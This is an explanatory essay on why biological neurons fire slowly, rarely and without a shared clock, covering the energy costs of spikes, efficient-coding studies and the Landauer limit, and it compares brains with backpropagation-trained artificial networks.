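# Why biological neurons are slow and asynchronous, and whether that design suits artificial networks trained by backpropagation

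## Biological neurons and artificial units

A neuron is a living cell that signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and some 100 trillion connections among them. An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple elements called units. It has many adjustable values, which a computer tunes on examples until the function does its task well. Today's language models and image recognisers are built on such networks.

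The shared name goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that either turns on or does not, and argued that a network of such devices could perform simple calculations. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt publicised the perceptron, a machine that learned by adjusting the strengths of its connections. *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, a Quanta Magazine article that traces this history, quotes the science historian Matthew Cobb, who calls the 1943 framework "complete rubbish" because nervous systems are wired quite differently.

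Most biological neurons fire infrequently, their pulses are all-or-nothing, and no shared clock synchronizes them. Artificial networks, by contrast, pass precise numbers from layer to layer on fast, clocked chips. They learn by backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates how each adjustable value contributed to an error. Researchers dispute whether the brain does anything similar.

### From synapse to spike

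A neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, receives signals at synapses, the junctions where the output fibres of other neurons come very close to its surface. When an electrical pulse reaches the end of one of these fibres, the fibre releases neurotransmitter molecules into the gap. The molecules attach to receptors on the receiving cell, channels in its membrane open, and ions (electrically charged atoms) flow through. The signal therefore changes from electrical to chemical and back nearly every time it passes from one neuron to another.

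The flow of ions changes the membrane voltage, the difference in electrical potential between the inside of the cell and its surroundings. *Neuronal Dynamics*, a textbook by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, gives a value of about −65 millivolts for a resting neuron. One pulse at an excitatory synapse temporarily raises the voltage by about 1 millivolt, while a pulse at an inhibitory synapse lowers it. Many synapses are on the dendrites, the branching extensions that collect input, and their effects combine at the soma, or cell body.

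When a neuron receives only a few inputs, their effects on its voltage roughly add up. If the voltage reaches a threshold some 20 to 30 millivolts above rest, the neuron fires an action potential, or spike, which is a pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one or two milliseconds. The spike travels down the axon, the cell's output fibre, without changing shape, and reaches synapses on other neurons, often more than 10,000 of them. Because each input contributes so little, Gerstner and colleagues estimate that 20 to 50 spikes must arrive within a short window to set off one spike in the receiving cell.

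A neuron emits the same spike whether its input pushes it just over its threshold or far over it, so the shape of a spike carries no information. Only the timing and number of spikes can vary. The number of spikes per second is called the firing rate. It is limited because for a short time after each spike, called the absolute refractory period, even very strong input cannot produce another.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire model

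One equation and one rule describe much of this. The equation treats the cell membrane as an imperfect insulator. Incoming current charges the membrane, and some of the charge leaks away.

$$\tau_m \frac{du}{dt} = -\,[u(t) - u_{\text{rest}}] + R\,I(t)$$

- $u(t)$ is the membrane voltage at time $t$, and $du/dt$ is how fast it is changing.
- $u_{\text{rest}}$ is the resting voltage.
- $I(t)$ is the current flowing in, from synapses or from an experimenter's electrode.
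- $R$ is the resistance of the membrane to leaking charge.
- $\tau_m$ is the membrane time constant, equal to $R$ times the membrane's capacity $C$ to store charge. It is the time over which the cell "forgets" an input, around 10 milliseconds in a typical neuron.

Part of the incoming current $I(t)$ leaks out through the resistance, and the rest charges the membrane. The leak current is $(u - u_{\text{rest}})/R$ by Ohm's law, and the charging current is $C\,du/dt$. Setting $I(t)$ equal to their sum and multiplying through by $R$ gives the equation above.

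When $u$ reaches the threshold $\vartheta$, the model records a spike at that instant and resets $u$ to some value below $\vartheta$. The textbook's section on *Integrate-And-Fire Models* does not describe the pulse itself, since only its timing matters to the cells downstream.

Suppose the model's threshold is 20 millivolts above rest and its time constant is 10 milliseconds. If a single input raises the voltage by 1 millivolt, that increase decays to 0.37 millivolts after 10 milliseconds and to 0.14 after 20. Twenty such inputs arriving together would trigger a spike, but a thousand per second, evenly spaced, would never trigger one because the leak holds the voltage at around 10 millivolts above rest.

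With a steady current, the voltage approaches $u_{\text{rest}} + RI$. If $RI$ is 19 millivolts, the neuron never fires. At 21 millivolts, it takes about 30 milliseconds to reach threshold, and because it starts from rest after each spike, it fires about 33 times a second. At 30 millivolts, it takes 11 milliseconds and fires about 90 times a second (ignoring the refractory period). The neuron thus converts the continuous strength of its input into a rate of identical pulses.

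The model represents the neuron as a single point, but the dendrites of many cortical neurons process signals locally before anything reaches the soma. According to Quanta Magazine, a modern artificial network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron.

### Units, layers and training

An artificial unit keeps the summing and drops most of the rest. It takes in some numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, and passes the total through a simple function $f$:

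$$a = f(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + b)$$

The weight $w_i$ sets how much input $i$ affects the total, and in which direction. It corresponds roughly to the strength of a synapse. The constant $b$, called the bias, shifts the total up or down. A common choice for $f$ leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if the inputs are 0.5 and 2, the weights are 3 and −0.5, and the bias is 0.2, then the total is 1.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7. Because this is positive, the unit outputs 0.7.

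An artificial unit outputs a real number at once, whereas a neuron needs time to convey a firing rate. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of neural computation, suggest reading the unit's output as something like a firing rate. They also list what this simplification leaves out, including the cell's spatial layout and the voltage that carries over from one moment to the next. The simplification let engineers train networks at large scale.

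A layer is a group of units that work side by side on the same inputs. In the simplest kind of network, each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer's outputs are the answer. Such a network has no memory, so its output depends only on the current input. Other designs carry information forward in time, usually in discrete steps.

Training a network requires a loss, a single number that measures how wrong its answers are. If the unit above should have output 1 instead of 0.7, one possible loss is the squared difference, 0.09. Raising the first weight from 3 to 3.1 moves the output to 0.75 and lowers the loss to 0.0625, so the change helps. Training repeats such small changes many times, adjusting all the weights together over many examples. Backpropagation finds which way to change every weight at once, which takes much less computation than testing each weight separately.

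The units and weights of an artificial network are numbers in a chip's memory, not physical parts, and running the network means doing arithmetic on them. The chip has a clock, a shared electrical signal that ticks at fixed intervals and keeps its circuits synchronized. The chip computes many units of a layer in parallel, but it computes the layers in order because each layer needs the previous layer's outputs. A brain has no shared clock signal that sets when every cell updates.

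### Four meanings of "slow"

People who call neurons slow may have any of four things in mind, and the figures behind them are far apart.

A typical neuron in the mammalian cortex fires only a few spikes per second on average, as Zheng and Meister (2024) note in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. Neurons can fire faster than this, but usually do not. Spikes use energy, which is a reason for the brain to produce few of them.

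Neurons can fire much faster than they do on average. A spike takes about a millisecond, which limits a neuron to roughly 1,000 spikes a second. Certain fibres that feed the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain involved in movement, can fire at up to 1,000 spikes a second, according to *Bassoon Speeds Vesicle Reloading at a Central Excitatory Synapse*. In the cortex, the quickest cells are the "fast-spiking" neurons, which inhibit their neighbours. In the slice recordings in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, their maximum average rate was 338 spikes a second in human tissue and 450 in monkey tissue. The fastest cortical neurons can therefore fire at a hundred or more times the rate of the average cortical neuron.

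Conduction speed is how quickly a spike travels along an axon. In the fastest nerve fibres, which are thick and sheathed in a fatty insulator called myelin, it is usually put at about 100 metres a second. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* gives about 50 metres a second for a fibre 10 micrometres across in cat nerves, and up to 27 for axons from the monkey cortex. Speed in myelinated fibres is proportional to diameter, according to *Mechanisms of sodium channel clustering and its influence on axonal impulse conduction*, so a 20-micrometre fibre should reach about 100 metres a second.

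Most of the brain's wiring carries signals far more slowly than the fastest nerve fibres. *Saltatory axonal conduction in the avian retina* reports a measured average of 0.65 metres a second for bare axons in the mouse retina. *Synaptic connections formed by patchy projections of pyramidal cells* gives estimates of 0.1 to 0.5 metres a second for signals moving sideways within the cat's visual cortex. At 0.3 metres a second, a spike takes 10 milliseconds to travel 3 millimetres, while in the fastest nerve fibres it travels a metre in that time.

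Computer chips run at one to a few gigahertz, or at least a billion clock ticks per second. A chip ticks about a million times during a single spike, and hundreds of millions of times for each spike that an average cortical neuron fires. These ratios somewhat overstate the neuron's disadvantage, because each tick advances a chip by only one small step of arithmetic, and computing the output of a large unit takes thousands of multiplications. A chip also shares its circuits among all the units of a network, whereas each neuron is separate hardware and all of them can work at once. Still, no reasonable adjustment closes the gap in the speed of a single element.

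Slow behaviour is the last of the four and the strangest. Zheng and Meister collected measurements of how much information people process per second in many different tasks. The measurements are in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second. A champion who inspects a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded has to identify one arrangement out of about $2^{65}$, which comes to just under 12 bits a second. Memorising binary digits gives about 5 bits a second. The rates for reading and recognising objects are higher, at roughly 30 to 50, so 10 bits a second is a rough figure.

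The senses take in information much faster than people act on it. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 gigabits a second. Zheng and Meister put the ratio of sensory input to behaviour at about 100 million. In Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Zheng asks why people live at 10 bits a second "when our neurons could do much more".

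The slowness of individual neurons does not explain why people process information so slowly. A spike carries about 2 bits, so a single cortical neuron firing a few times a second transmits around 10 bits a second, as much as a whole person. The optic nerve, which has a million axons that communicate by spikes, has a capacity of about 100 megabits a second under strong stimulation. Slow neurons do add delay, since every step in a chain of them takes time, but they do not limit the total flow of information when a great many work in parallel.

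The bottleneck seems to come from how the brain organises its work. The early stages of vision and hearing process thousands of things at once, but deliberate thought handles one thing at a time. People given two tasks at once have to delay the second, and even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one by one. This limit may date back to the first nervous systems, which steered a body that could only be in one place. But Zheng and Meister find no convincing explanation of how the brain's circuitry enforces it. A shortage of neurons is an unlikely cause, since one realistic model of simple decision-making needs only 2,000 simulated cells.

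Jiang (2026) finds the figure less puzzling, pointing out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that it counts only choices that change the outcome of a task. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube takes finely timed control of many muscles, constantly corrected by touch, but counts as a single choice. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious control of standing and walking would give a far higher rate, though he accepted the estimate for conscious tasks. Both points narrow what the 10 bits describe, but they don't support the idea that slow neurons are to blame, because the same neurons also run this fast, unconscious control.

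### Three claims

Comparisons of brains with artificial networks tend to run together three claims that need different kinds of evidence.

1. Brains are slow and clockless for reasons of their own. On this view the design follows from living tissue and a tight energy budget, so it may have little to offer a machine built from other materials.
2. Brain-like learning rules lose wherever backpropagation can be used. Al Mubasher and Awad find that the largest working networks still rely on backpropagation or close relatives of it. They add that today's chips favour the kind of arithmetic it needs, so its record partly reflects the hardware.
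3. The two kinds of network converge in function and differ in form. Quanta Magazine describes work by Ev Fedorenko's group at MIT in which the activity of different artificial networks resembled one another's and also the brain's, despite the very different construction.

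## Why neurons fire rarely: the cost of a spike

The claim that brains are slow for reasons specific to them rests largely on their energy use. If a neuron's task were to send as much information per second as possible, its low firing rate would be a poor design. *Metabolically Efficient Codes in The Retina* (Balasubramanian and Berry, 2001) estimates that a neuron would send the most information at about 100 spikes a second. The paper divides time into windows as long as the refractory period, about 5 milliseconds, so each window holds at most one spike. A series of windows carries the most information when spikes and silences are equally likely, because it is then hardest to predict. The measured rates it cites are much lower, at 1 to 5 spikes a second for the cells that send signals out of the salamander's eye and 1 to 4 for cells in the rat's cortex.

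Many neuroscientists explain the difference by proposing that evolution favours neurons that send the most information per unit of energy. On this view neurons maximise bits per joule, not bits per second. (A joule is the standard unit of energy. Biologists often count molecules of ATP instead, the fuel that cells use for most of their work.)

### The best firing rate for a given cost

Levy and Baxter (1996) worked out what this would mean for firing rates in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*. In the simplest case, a neuron is either silent or firing in each time window. A silent window costs 1 unit of energy, and a window with a spike costs $r$ units. If the neuron fires with probability $p$, the average cost of a window is

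$$E(p) = (1-p) + rp$$

and the most information that a window can carry, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

$H$ is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, where the outcome becomes certain. The efficient neuron maximises $H/E$. At the maximum the derivative of this ratio is zero, so $H'(p)E(p) = H(p)E'(p)$, where $H'(p) = \log_2\frac{1-p}{p}$ and $E'(p) = r - 1$. After substitution most of the terms cancel, leaving $\log_2 p = r\log_2(1-p)$, or

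$$p = (1-p)^r.$$

This equation has one solution for each value of $r$:

| Cost of firing, $r$ | Best firing probability, $p$ | Bits per window | Bits per unit of energy, relative to $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | about 0.165 | 0.65 | 1.4 |
| 100 | about 0.033 | 0.21 | 2.5 |

When a spike uses 100 times as much energy as staying silent, the most energy-efficient neuron sends only a fifth of the information it could, but it uses less than a tenth of the energy it would need to fire half the time.

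Rare spikes are efficient because a rare event carries more information than a common one. But a neuron uses energy to stay alive and ready to fire even when it is silent, so long silences are wasteful too. If silence used no energy, the most efficient firing probability would approach zero.

### What the human cortex can afford

To apply the formula, we need to know how much energy a spike uses. David Attwell and Simon Laughlin calculated this for rodent neurons in 2001 by adding up the ions that cross the membrane at each stage of signalling and the ATP the cell needs to pump them back. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled their figures up to the human cortex, where neurons have longer branches and more synapses.

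Lennie estimates that each spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times the figure for the rat. The currents that the spike sets off in other neurons account for about half of this. The average cell makes 17,500 synapses, and Lennie assumes that half of them fail to respond to any given spike. Another third is used to carry the spike along the axon, which has some 100 millimetres of branches within the cortex.

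He then works out how many spikes the cortex can pay for.

1. The cortex weighs about 475 grams. From its consumption of glucose, Lennie estimates that it uses $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ ATP molecules a minute.
2. About half of this, $1.7 \times 10^{21}$, drives the pumps that move sodium and potassium ions back across cell membranes.
3. Maintaining the resting voltage of neurons and of glia, the brain's support cells, takes $1.3 \times 10^{21}$.
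4. That leaves $3.9 \times 10^{20}$ a minute for spikes. Shared among $1.9 \times 10^{10}$ cortical neurons, it comes to about 340 million ATP molecules per neuron per second.
5. Ion pumping accounts for 2.2 billion of the 2.4 billion molecules that a spike costs. Dividing 340 million by 2.2 billion gives an average of 0.16 spikes a second, or one spike every six seconds.

Some neurons can fire much faster than the average. Lennie counts 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 a second, as a strong signal. The cortex has enough energy for 1 neuron in 312 to fire at this rate if all the others stay silent. If every cortical neuron averaged 1.8 spikes a second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

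The calculation assumes that the brain cannot simply draw more energy when it has more to do, and recent evidence supports this. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) describes a review by neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar's group of brain-imaging studies, which found that a brain working on a task uses only about 5% more energy than a resting one. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* (Larios, Sullere and Gu, 2025) adds that the brain stores very little energy and that its total blood flow stays roughly constant, although busy regions receive a larger share.

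The figure of 0.16 spikes a second is less certain. Lennie calculates the energy available for spikes by subtracting one large, uncertain number from another, so a modest error in either changes the result a great deal. Published values for the share of energy that drives the pumps run from 40% to 60%. Lennie calculates that the low end would allow 0.02 spikes a second and the high end 0.30. When he changes several assumptions at once, all in the direction that allows more spikes, he gets 0.94, which is about six times his best estimate but still less than one spike a second.

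Later work has lowered estimates of one part of the energy a spike uses. Early estimates relied on the squid's giant axon, where sodium ions flow in while potassium ions are already flowing out. The two currents partly cancel, so the cell must pump back ions that did not change the voltage. In *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates*, Sengupta, Stemmler and colleagues (2010) found that several models of mammalian neurons come close to using the minimum energy needed to charge the membrane. According to *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System*, the sodium current in some fibres of the rat's hippocampus dies away quickly and the potassium current starts late, so the two barely overlap.

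Spikes that use less energy would not change Lennie's conclusion much, because synapses account for most of the energy he attributes to each spike. Even if spikes used no energy travelling through axons and dendrites, his estimate of the average firing rate would rise only to about 0.27 spikes a second.

Researchers still rely on Lennie's estimate. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026), a paper on artificial networks that keep most units silent, uses it to argue that sparse activity is a metabolic necessity. But energy budgets differ between studies. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026), which models the effects of sleep on a spiking network, assigns about 16% of the energy to producing spikes and carrying them to the synapses, compared with around 5% in Lennie's figures.

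Lennie's average is far below the few spikes a second that experimenters usually record. He suggests that recordings overstate the average because electrodes find active neurons more easily than silent ones. Most of the recordings also come from other animals. Human cortex uses only a third as much glucose per gram as rat cortex, and each of its spikes takes more energy, so fewer of its neurons can be active. As a check, Lennie looked at the human visual cortex, whose glucose use rises by about 50% when people go from darkness to a rich flickering display. This increase would supply enough energy for between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25 neurons to signal strongly.

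Lennie's energy estimates also give a value for $r$. A neuron signalling strongly uses more than 100 times as much energy as it would at rest over the same period, so Levy and Baxter's formula implies that about 3% of neurons should be active at once. The cortex has enough energy for only about 0.3%. If 3% of the neurons in a busy region were signalling strongly, roughly nine tenths of the cortex would have to be quiet. Lennie suggests that this is one reason the brain needs attention, which directs its limited energy to the task at hand.

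### Sending signals costs more than combining them

In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021), William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimate that computation in the cortex uses 0.1 watts of ATP and communication uses 3.5 watts. Computation here means combining inputs until the neuron reaches its threshold, and communication means sending spikes along axons and releasing transmitter. The whole brain takes in about 20 watts of glucose. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) had already argued that communication accounts for most of a neuron's energy use.

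The ratio of 35 to 1 suggests that a brain under pressure to save energy should cut communication before computation. But the ratio depends on which processes are counted as communication and which as computation. It is also hard to reconcile with Lennie's energy budget, in which currents in the receiving cells account for half the energy used by each spike.

Levy and Calvert also found that a neuron's computation uses about $10^8$ times the thermodynamic minimum energy. So when neuroscientists call neurons efficient, they mean efficient for cells that are made of membranes, ions and proteins and have to respond in time to be useful.

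### Axons and eyes

If sending information takes a lot of energy and material, a neuron that sends more of it should need more of both. *Why Do Axons Differ in Caliber?* (Perge, Niven and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 16 groups of nerve fibres in guinea pigs, rats, monkeys, locusts and octopuses. The fibres ranged from about 0.1 to 10 micrometres across, and thin ones were the most common. For nine of the groups, the paper also estimated the average firing rate, which rose from about 1 spike a second in thin fibres to more than 100 in thick ones.

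They explain the preference for thin axons by a law of diminishing returns. In 5-millisecond windows without noise, a neuron firing 4 times a second can send at most 28 bits a second. At 8 spikes a second the limit is 48 bits, because each spike is less surprising. An axon must therefore more than double its firing rate to double its information. Since diameter rises roughly in line with firing rate, and volume with the square of diameter, doubling the information more than quadruples the axon's volume and energy use. It is more efficient to split a message among several thin axons, unless the receiving cell needs it all in one place.

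Sterling and Laughlin (2015), in *Neural Design*, turn this into a rule for building brains: send at the lowest acceptable rate.

The survey shows that axon thickness and firing rate are correlated, but not that one requires the other. Thick axons also conduct faster, which could be why some are thick. Two later experiments give mixed evidence. *Resilience of compound action potential peaks to high‐frequency firing* reports that large axons in the mouse's optic nerve withstand rapid firing better than small ones, whose sodium balance runs down. In *Importin 13-dependent axon diameter growth regulates conduction speeds along myelinated CNS axons*, a mutation made one large axon in a fish thinner than normal, but it still followed trains of stimuli at up to 1,000 a second.

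Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, recorded from light-sensing cells in the eyes of four species of fly. They measured how much information each cell sent and calculated how much ATP it needed to pump its ions. In bright light, the cells of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* sent about 200 bits a second, while those of a large, fast-flying flesh fly sent about 1,100.

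The most powerful cells used about 25 times as much energy as the fruit fly's to transmit five or six times as much information. They used a lot of energy even in the dark, when they had no signal to transmit. Within any one cell, however, each bit took less energy as the light grew brighter, because the fixed energy needed to stay ready, about 20% of the cell's maximum consumption, was spread over more bits. A fly with better eyes than it needs therefore uses extra energy all the time. These cells signal with continuously varying voltages instead of spikes, so the trade-off between energy and information also exists in neurons that don't spike.

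### Changing the strength of a synapse

In *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses*, Harris, Jolivet and colleagues (2015) changed one property of a neuron and measured the effect, whereas the comparisons above take neurons as they are. They used slices of rat brain to study the connection between the optic nerve and the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. They stimulated the incoming fibres with spike trains recorded from retinal cells responding to natural scenes.

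Only 19% of the spikes reaching the relay produced an outgoing spike. Outgoing spikes were as informative as incoming ones, at nearly 5 bits each, but because there were far fewer of them, the relay received about 94 bits a second and sent on only 18.

Harris and colleagues then used a computer-controlled electrode to imitate stronger and weaker synapses. The electrode injected the current that would have flowed if the synapse's conductance (how easily ions pass through it) had been from a tenth to 12 times its natural value. A stronger synapse could transmit four times as much information, but energy use rose faster, and at 12 times the natural conductance the cell sent less than half as many bits per ATP molecule. Efficiency peaked at the natural value in six of the ten cells, and between half and three times that value in three more. The average optimum was 0.90 times the natural conductance,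 with a standard error of 0.10.

The result was not guaranteed, since the natural strength could have been far from the peak. But it concerns a single, unusually strong synapse in a slice of tissue, with inputs from the cortex cut off and inhibition blocked.

In *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses*, Harris, Engl and colleagues (2019) studied the next synapses along the pathway, which are much weaker and carry signals from the thalamus to the visual cortex. In their simulation, efficiency again peaked at the natural conductance, while a 20% increase in conductance gave 16% more information. When they left out inhibition, the peak moved to 0.8 times the natural value.

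They also tested six real cells. The average peak was near the natural conductance, but they had too few data to locate it exactly. In these recordings the information transmitted was also close to its maximum at the natural conductance, so a synapse built to maximise information would have looked much the same. The experiment therefore gives weaker support than the one on the thalamus.

Stone (2026), in *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance*, took the data from the thalamus and asked why efficiency falls as it does on either side of the peak. He starts from an earlier finding that, in synapses that waste no energy, the ratio of signal to noise grows as the fifth power of the energy budget. He assumes that the budget is proportional to the conductance $G$, where $G = 1$ is the natural value. Information then grows as the logarithm of $1 + bG^5$, while energy grows in proportion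 to $G$. Efficiency relative to its natural value is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(G)}{\varepsilon(1)} = \frac{\log_2(1 + bG^5)}{G\,\log_2(1 + b)}.$$

As $G$ increases, the information first rises steeply and efficiency improves, but then the logarithm flattens while energy use keeps rising. The curve accounts for 77% of the variation in the data ($R^2 = 0.769$) over a 120-fold range of conductance. At three times the natural conductance, the formula gives 70% of peak efficiency, compared with 73% in the experiment. At 0.3 times, it gives 20%, compared with a measured 38%.

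Stone describes the model as having no free parameters, because he did not adjust it to fit the points. But he set $b$ to 142.32 by requiring the curve to be highest at $G = 1$, where Harris and colleagues had already found the maximum, so the model does not predict the peak. It does predict the shape of the fall on either side. It also implies that each spike conveys 3.58 bits, which is very close to the 3.6 that an earlier study measured at the same kind of synapse but lower than the 4.7 from the experiment he was modelling.

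### What a good fit proves

Biologists usually know how a neuron behaves before they work out what its behaviour might optimise, and they have some freedom in choosing which energy use to count. With Lennie's energy figures and windows of 5 milliseconds, that choice changes the best firing rate given by $p = (1-p)^r$. If a silent neuron is counted as using only the energy that maintains its resting voltage, $r$ is about 560 and the best rate is 1.7 spikes a second. If it is counted as using its share of all the energy the cortex uses for anything other than spikes, $r$ is about 180 and the best rate is 4.2.

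Both rates are at least ten times the 0.16 spikes a second in Lennie's energy budget, although both look realistic and a researcher could defend either definition. At 4.2 spikes a second, the cortex would use about four times as much energy as it does. The same energy figures can therefore give an optimal rate that matches the usual recordings but exceeds what the energy budget allows.

Levy and Baxter's formula describes a noiseless neuron, whose output perfectly reflects its message. Treves and Panzeri (1999) doubted that the best code for such a neuron would have any particular value for a noisy one, and pointed out that slightly different assumptions make other codes optimal. *The effect of inhibition on rate code efficiency indicators* notes that realistic noise makes the problem much harder to solve.

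Balasubramanian and Berry answered part of this objection by measuring the noise. They recorded from 12 cells in salamander retinas, which respond to flickering light with short bursts of spikes, and treated bursts of different sizes as different symbols. They repeated the same flicker many times to find how often a cell produced the wrong number of spikes. From this noise and the energy each size of burst uses, they calculated how often an efficient cell should produce each size. The measured frequencies agreed well with the calculation. This is a harder test than predicting an average rate because the whole distribution has to match, but it still assumes that each burst is a separate message.

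Efficiency also varies across animals. *The Natural Variation of a Neural Code* compares a single visual neuron, H1, in blowflies and flesh flies watching the same stimuli. The blowfly's neuron sent 20% more information but fired about 45% more often, so each spike carried less information on average. Blowflies may need the extra information, so this result is compatible with the rule that neurons send at the lowest acceptable rate. But unless someone can measure how much information an animal needs, almost any firing rate can be called the lowest acceptable one.

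An animal may need to avoid harmful mistakes more than it needs information as such. *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes* describes a blowfly choosing among flowers, where some mistakes lose it more food than others. The fly would do better with a code that is most precise where mistakes lose the most food than with one that represents every difference equally well.

The best evidence that energy shapes neurons comes from changing something about a neuron and testing whether it was already near peak energy efficiency, as Harris and colleagues did in the thalamus. Experiments can also change the energy supply. In experiments Stone cites, severe starvation led neurons in the cortex to cut back their large synapses, the least efficient in his model, more than their small ones.

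## Whether physics or biology sets the speed

A tight energy budget explains why neurons fire rarely, but it does not show whether every efficient thinking machine must be slow. A machine that runs on as little power as a brain should also be slow if moving information takes a lot of energy in any material. But if the high energy use comes from membranes and salt water, a machine made of other parts could be both fast and efficient.

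In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell (2022) argues that a machine with the brain's power budget works best if it is slow, whatever it is made of. He starts from a physics result about the energy needed to erase information.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a machine resets it to 0 without keeping any record of what was there. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy (a measure of how many states it could be in) has fallen. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat. The minimum heat for one bit is

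$$Q = k_B T \ln 2,$$

where $T$ is the absolute temperature and $k_B$, Boltzmann's constant, converts temperature into energy. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, put this at $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature, and note that modern computers use about a billion times more. Physicists first measured the heat in 2012. According to Johnston (2012), in *Wiping data will cost you energy*, they tracked a tiny bead as it flipped between two wells created by a laser.

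The formula doesn't include time, so it doesn't set a speed, but erasing a bit quickly takes more energy. *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020) explains that several studies suggest the minimum is Landauer's value plus an amount inversely proportional to the time allowed. If a machine halves the time for each erasure, this extra energy per bit doubles. The machine also erases twice as many bits a second, so the extra power quadruples. Physics therefore favours slow machines when power is scarce, but this alone doesn't determine how slow they should be.

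### Cannell's argument

Cannell's first premise is that moving signals accounts for most energy use. He treats a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which uses 0.1 to 1 electronvolt to pass on a bit. He sets this energy at roughly 5 to 50 times the Landauer limit because a bit held with only the minimum would be wrong half the time. At the upper end, sending one bit a millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules ($10^{-13}$ joules), close to what wires on real chips use. At 10 bits a second along a billion metres of axons and dendrites, the brain's wiring would need about 1 watt.

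Figures for today's computers support the premise that communication takes more energy than computation. In *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026), adding two 32-bit numbers takes 380 femtojoules, while fetching 64 bits takes 7,500 femtojoules from a small memory on the same chip and 350,000 from the fast memory next to it. Shrinking transistors has not helped much. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) reports that the energy for arithmetic fell threefold between two generations of chips, while the energy for reaching ordinary memory stayed the same. Levy and Calvert's ratio of 35 to 1 between communication and computation in the cortex also supports the premise.

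If each bit takes a similar amount of energy to move, a fixed power budget also fixes the total traffic. Suppose a machine stores $M$ bits, reads all of them $f$ times a second and uses energy $E$ for each bit it reads. Its power is

$$P = M f E.$$

With $P$ and $E$ fixed, a larger $M$ requires a smaller $f$. A memory of $10^{15}$ bits read once a second produces the same traffic as a memory of a million bits read a billion times a second. In practice, a smaller memory also has shorter wires, which lower $E$, so the tradeoff is not exactly one for one. Chip designers face a similar choice. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes designs from Groq and Cerebras that keep data in memory on the chip, which gives them more bandwidth but less capacity.

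Cannell then argues that a learning machine needs the large memory, because it has to store at least its own history of observations. He estimates that a person takes in about a million bits a second after compression, for about a billion seconds, which makes $10^{15}$ bits. The brain's $2 \times 10^{14}$ synapses, at 5 bits each, store about the same amount.

So a brain that runs on 10 watts (his figure) should have a huge memory and read it slowly. He calculates that an equivalent machine would also use about 10 watts at the brain's top speed of 1,000 steps a second, but 10 kilowatts at a million steps a second and 10 megawatts at a billion. He estimates that electronic circuits at the brain's low voltages could still switch a thousand times faster than neurons, so low voltage isn't what limits the brain's speed.

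The match between a lifetime's input and the brain's storage is the weakest part of this argument. People forget most of what they see and hear, so we can't tell much about how much memory they need from the input unless we also know what fraction they keep. The premise can still hold without the match, since there are other reasons to want a large memory, but it would no longer specify how large.

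### Is the brain near the limit?

Cannell concludes that the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of the thermodynamic limit for its size. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a rebuttal on the same forum, objects that he mistakes engineering practice for physical law. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but not for moving one. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and slowing it down could in principle recover the energy used to launch it.

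The rebuttal also disputes the factor of about 50 that Cannell adds for reliability. A bit needs a high energy barrier to keep it from flipping by accident, but a machine can recover part of that energy when it erases the bit. Cannell replied under the post that he meant only conventional computers, which do not recover the energy, and agreed that he should say so more carefully.

Both sides cite Mike Frank, a specialist in computers that avoid erasing information. Frank explained in the discussion under a follow-up post, *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, that his higher figure applied to conventional designs. Cleverer methods of erasure can in theory come closer to Landauer's minimum, but they generally take longer, and most analyses leave out the energy needed to control them.

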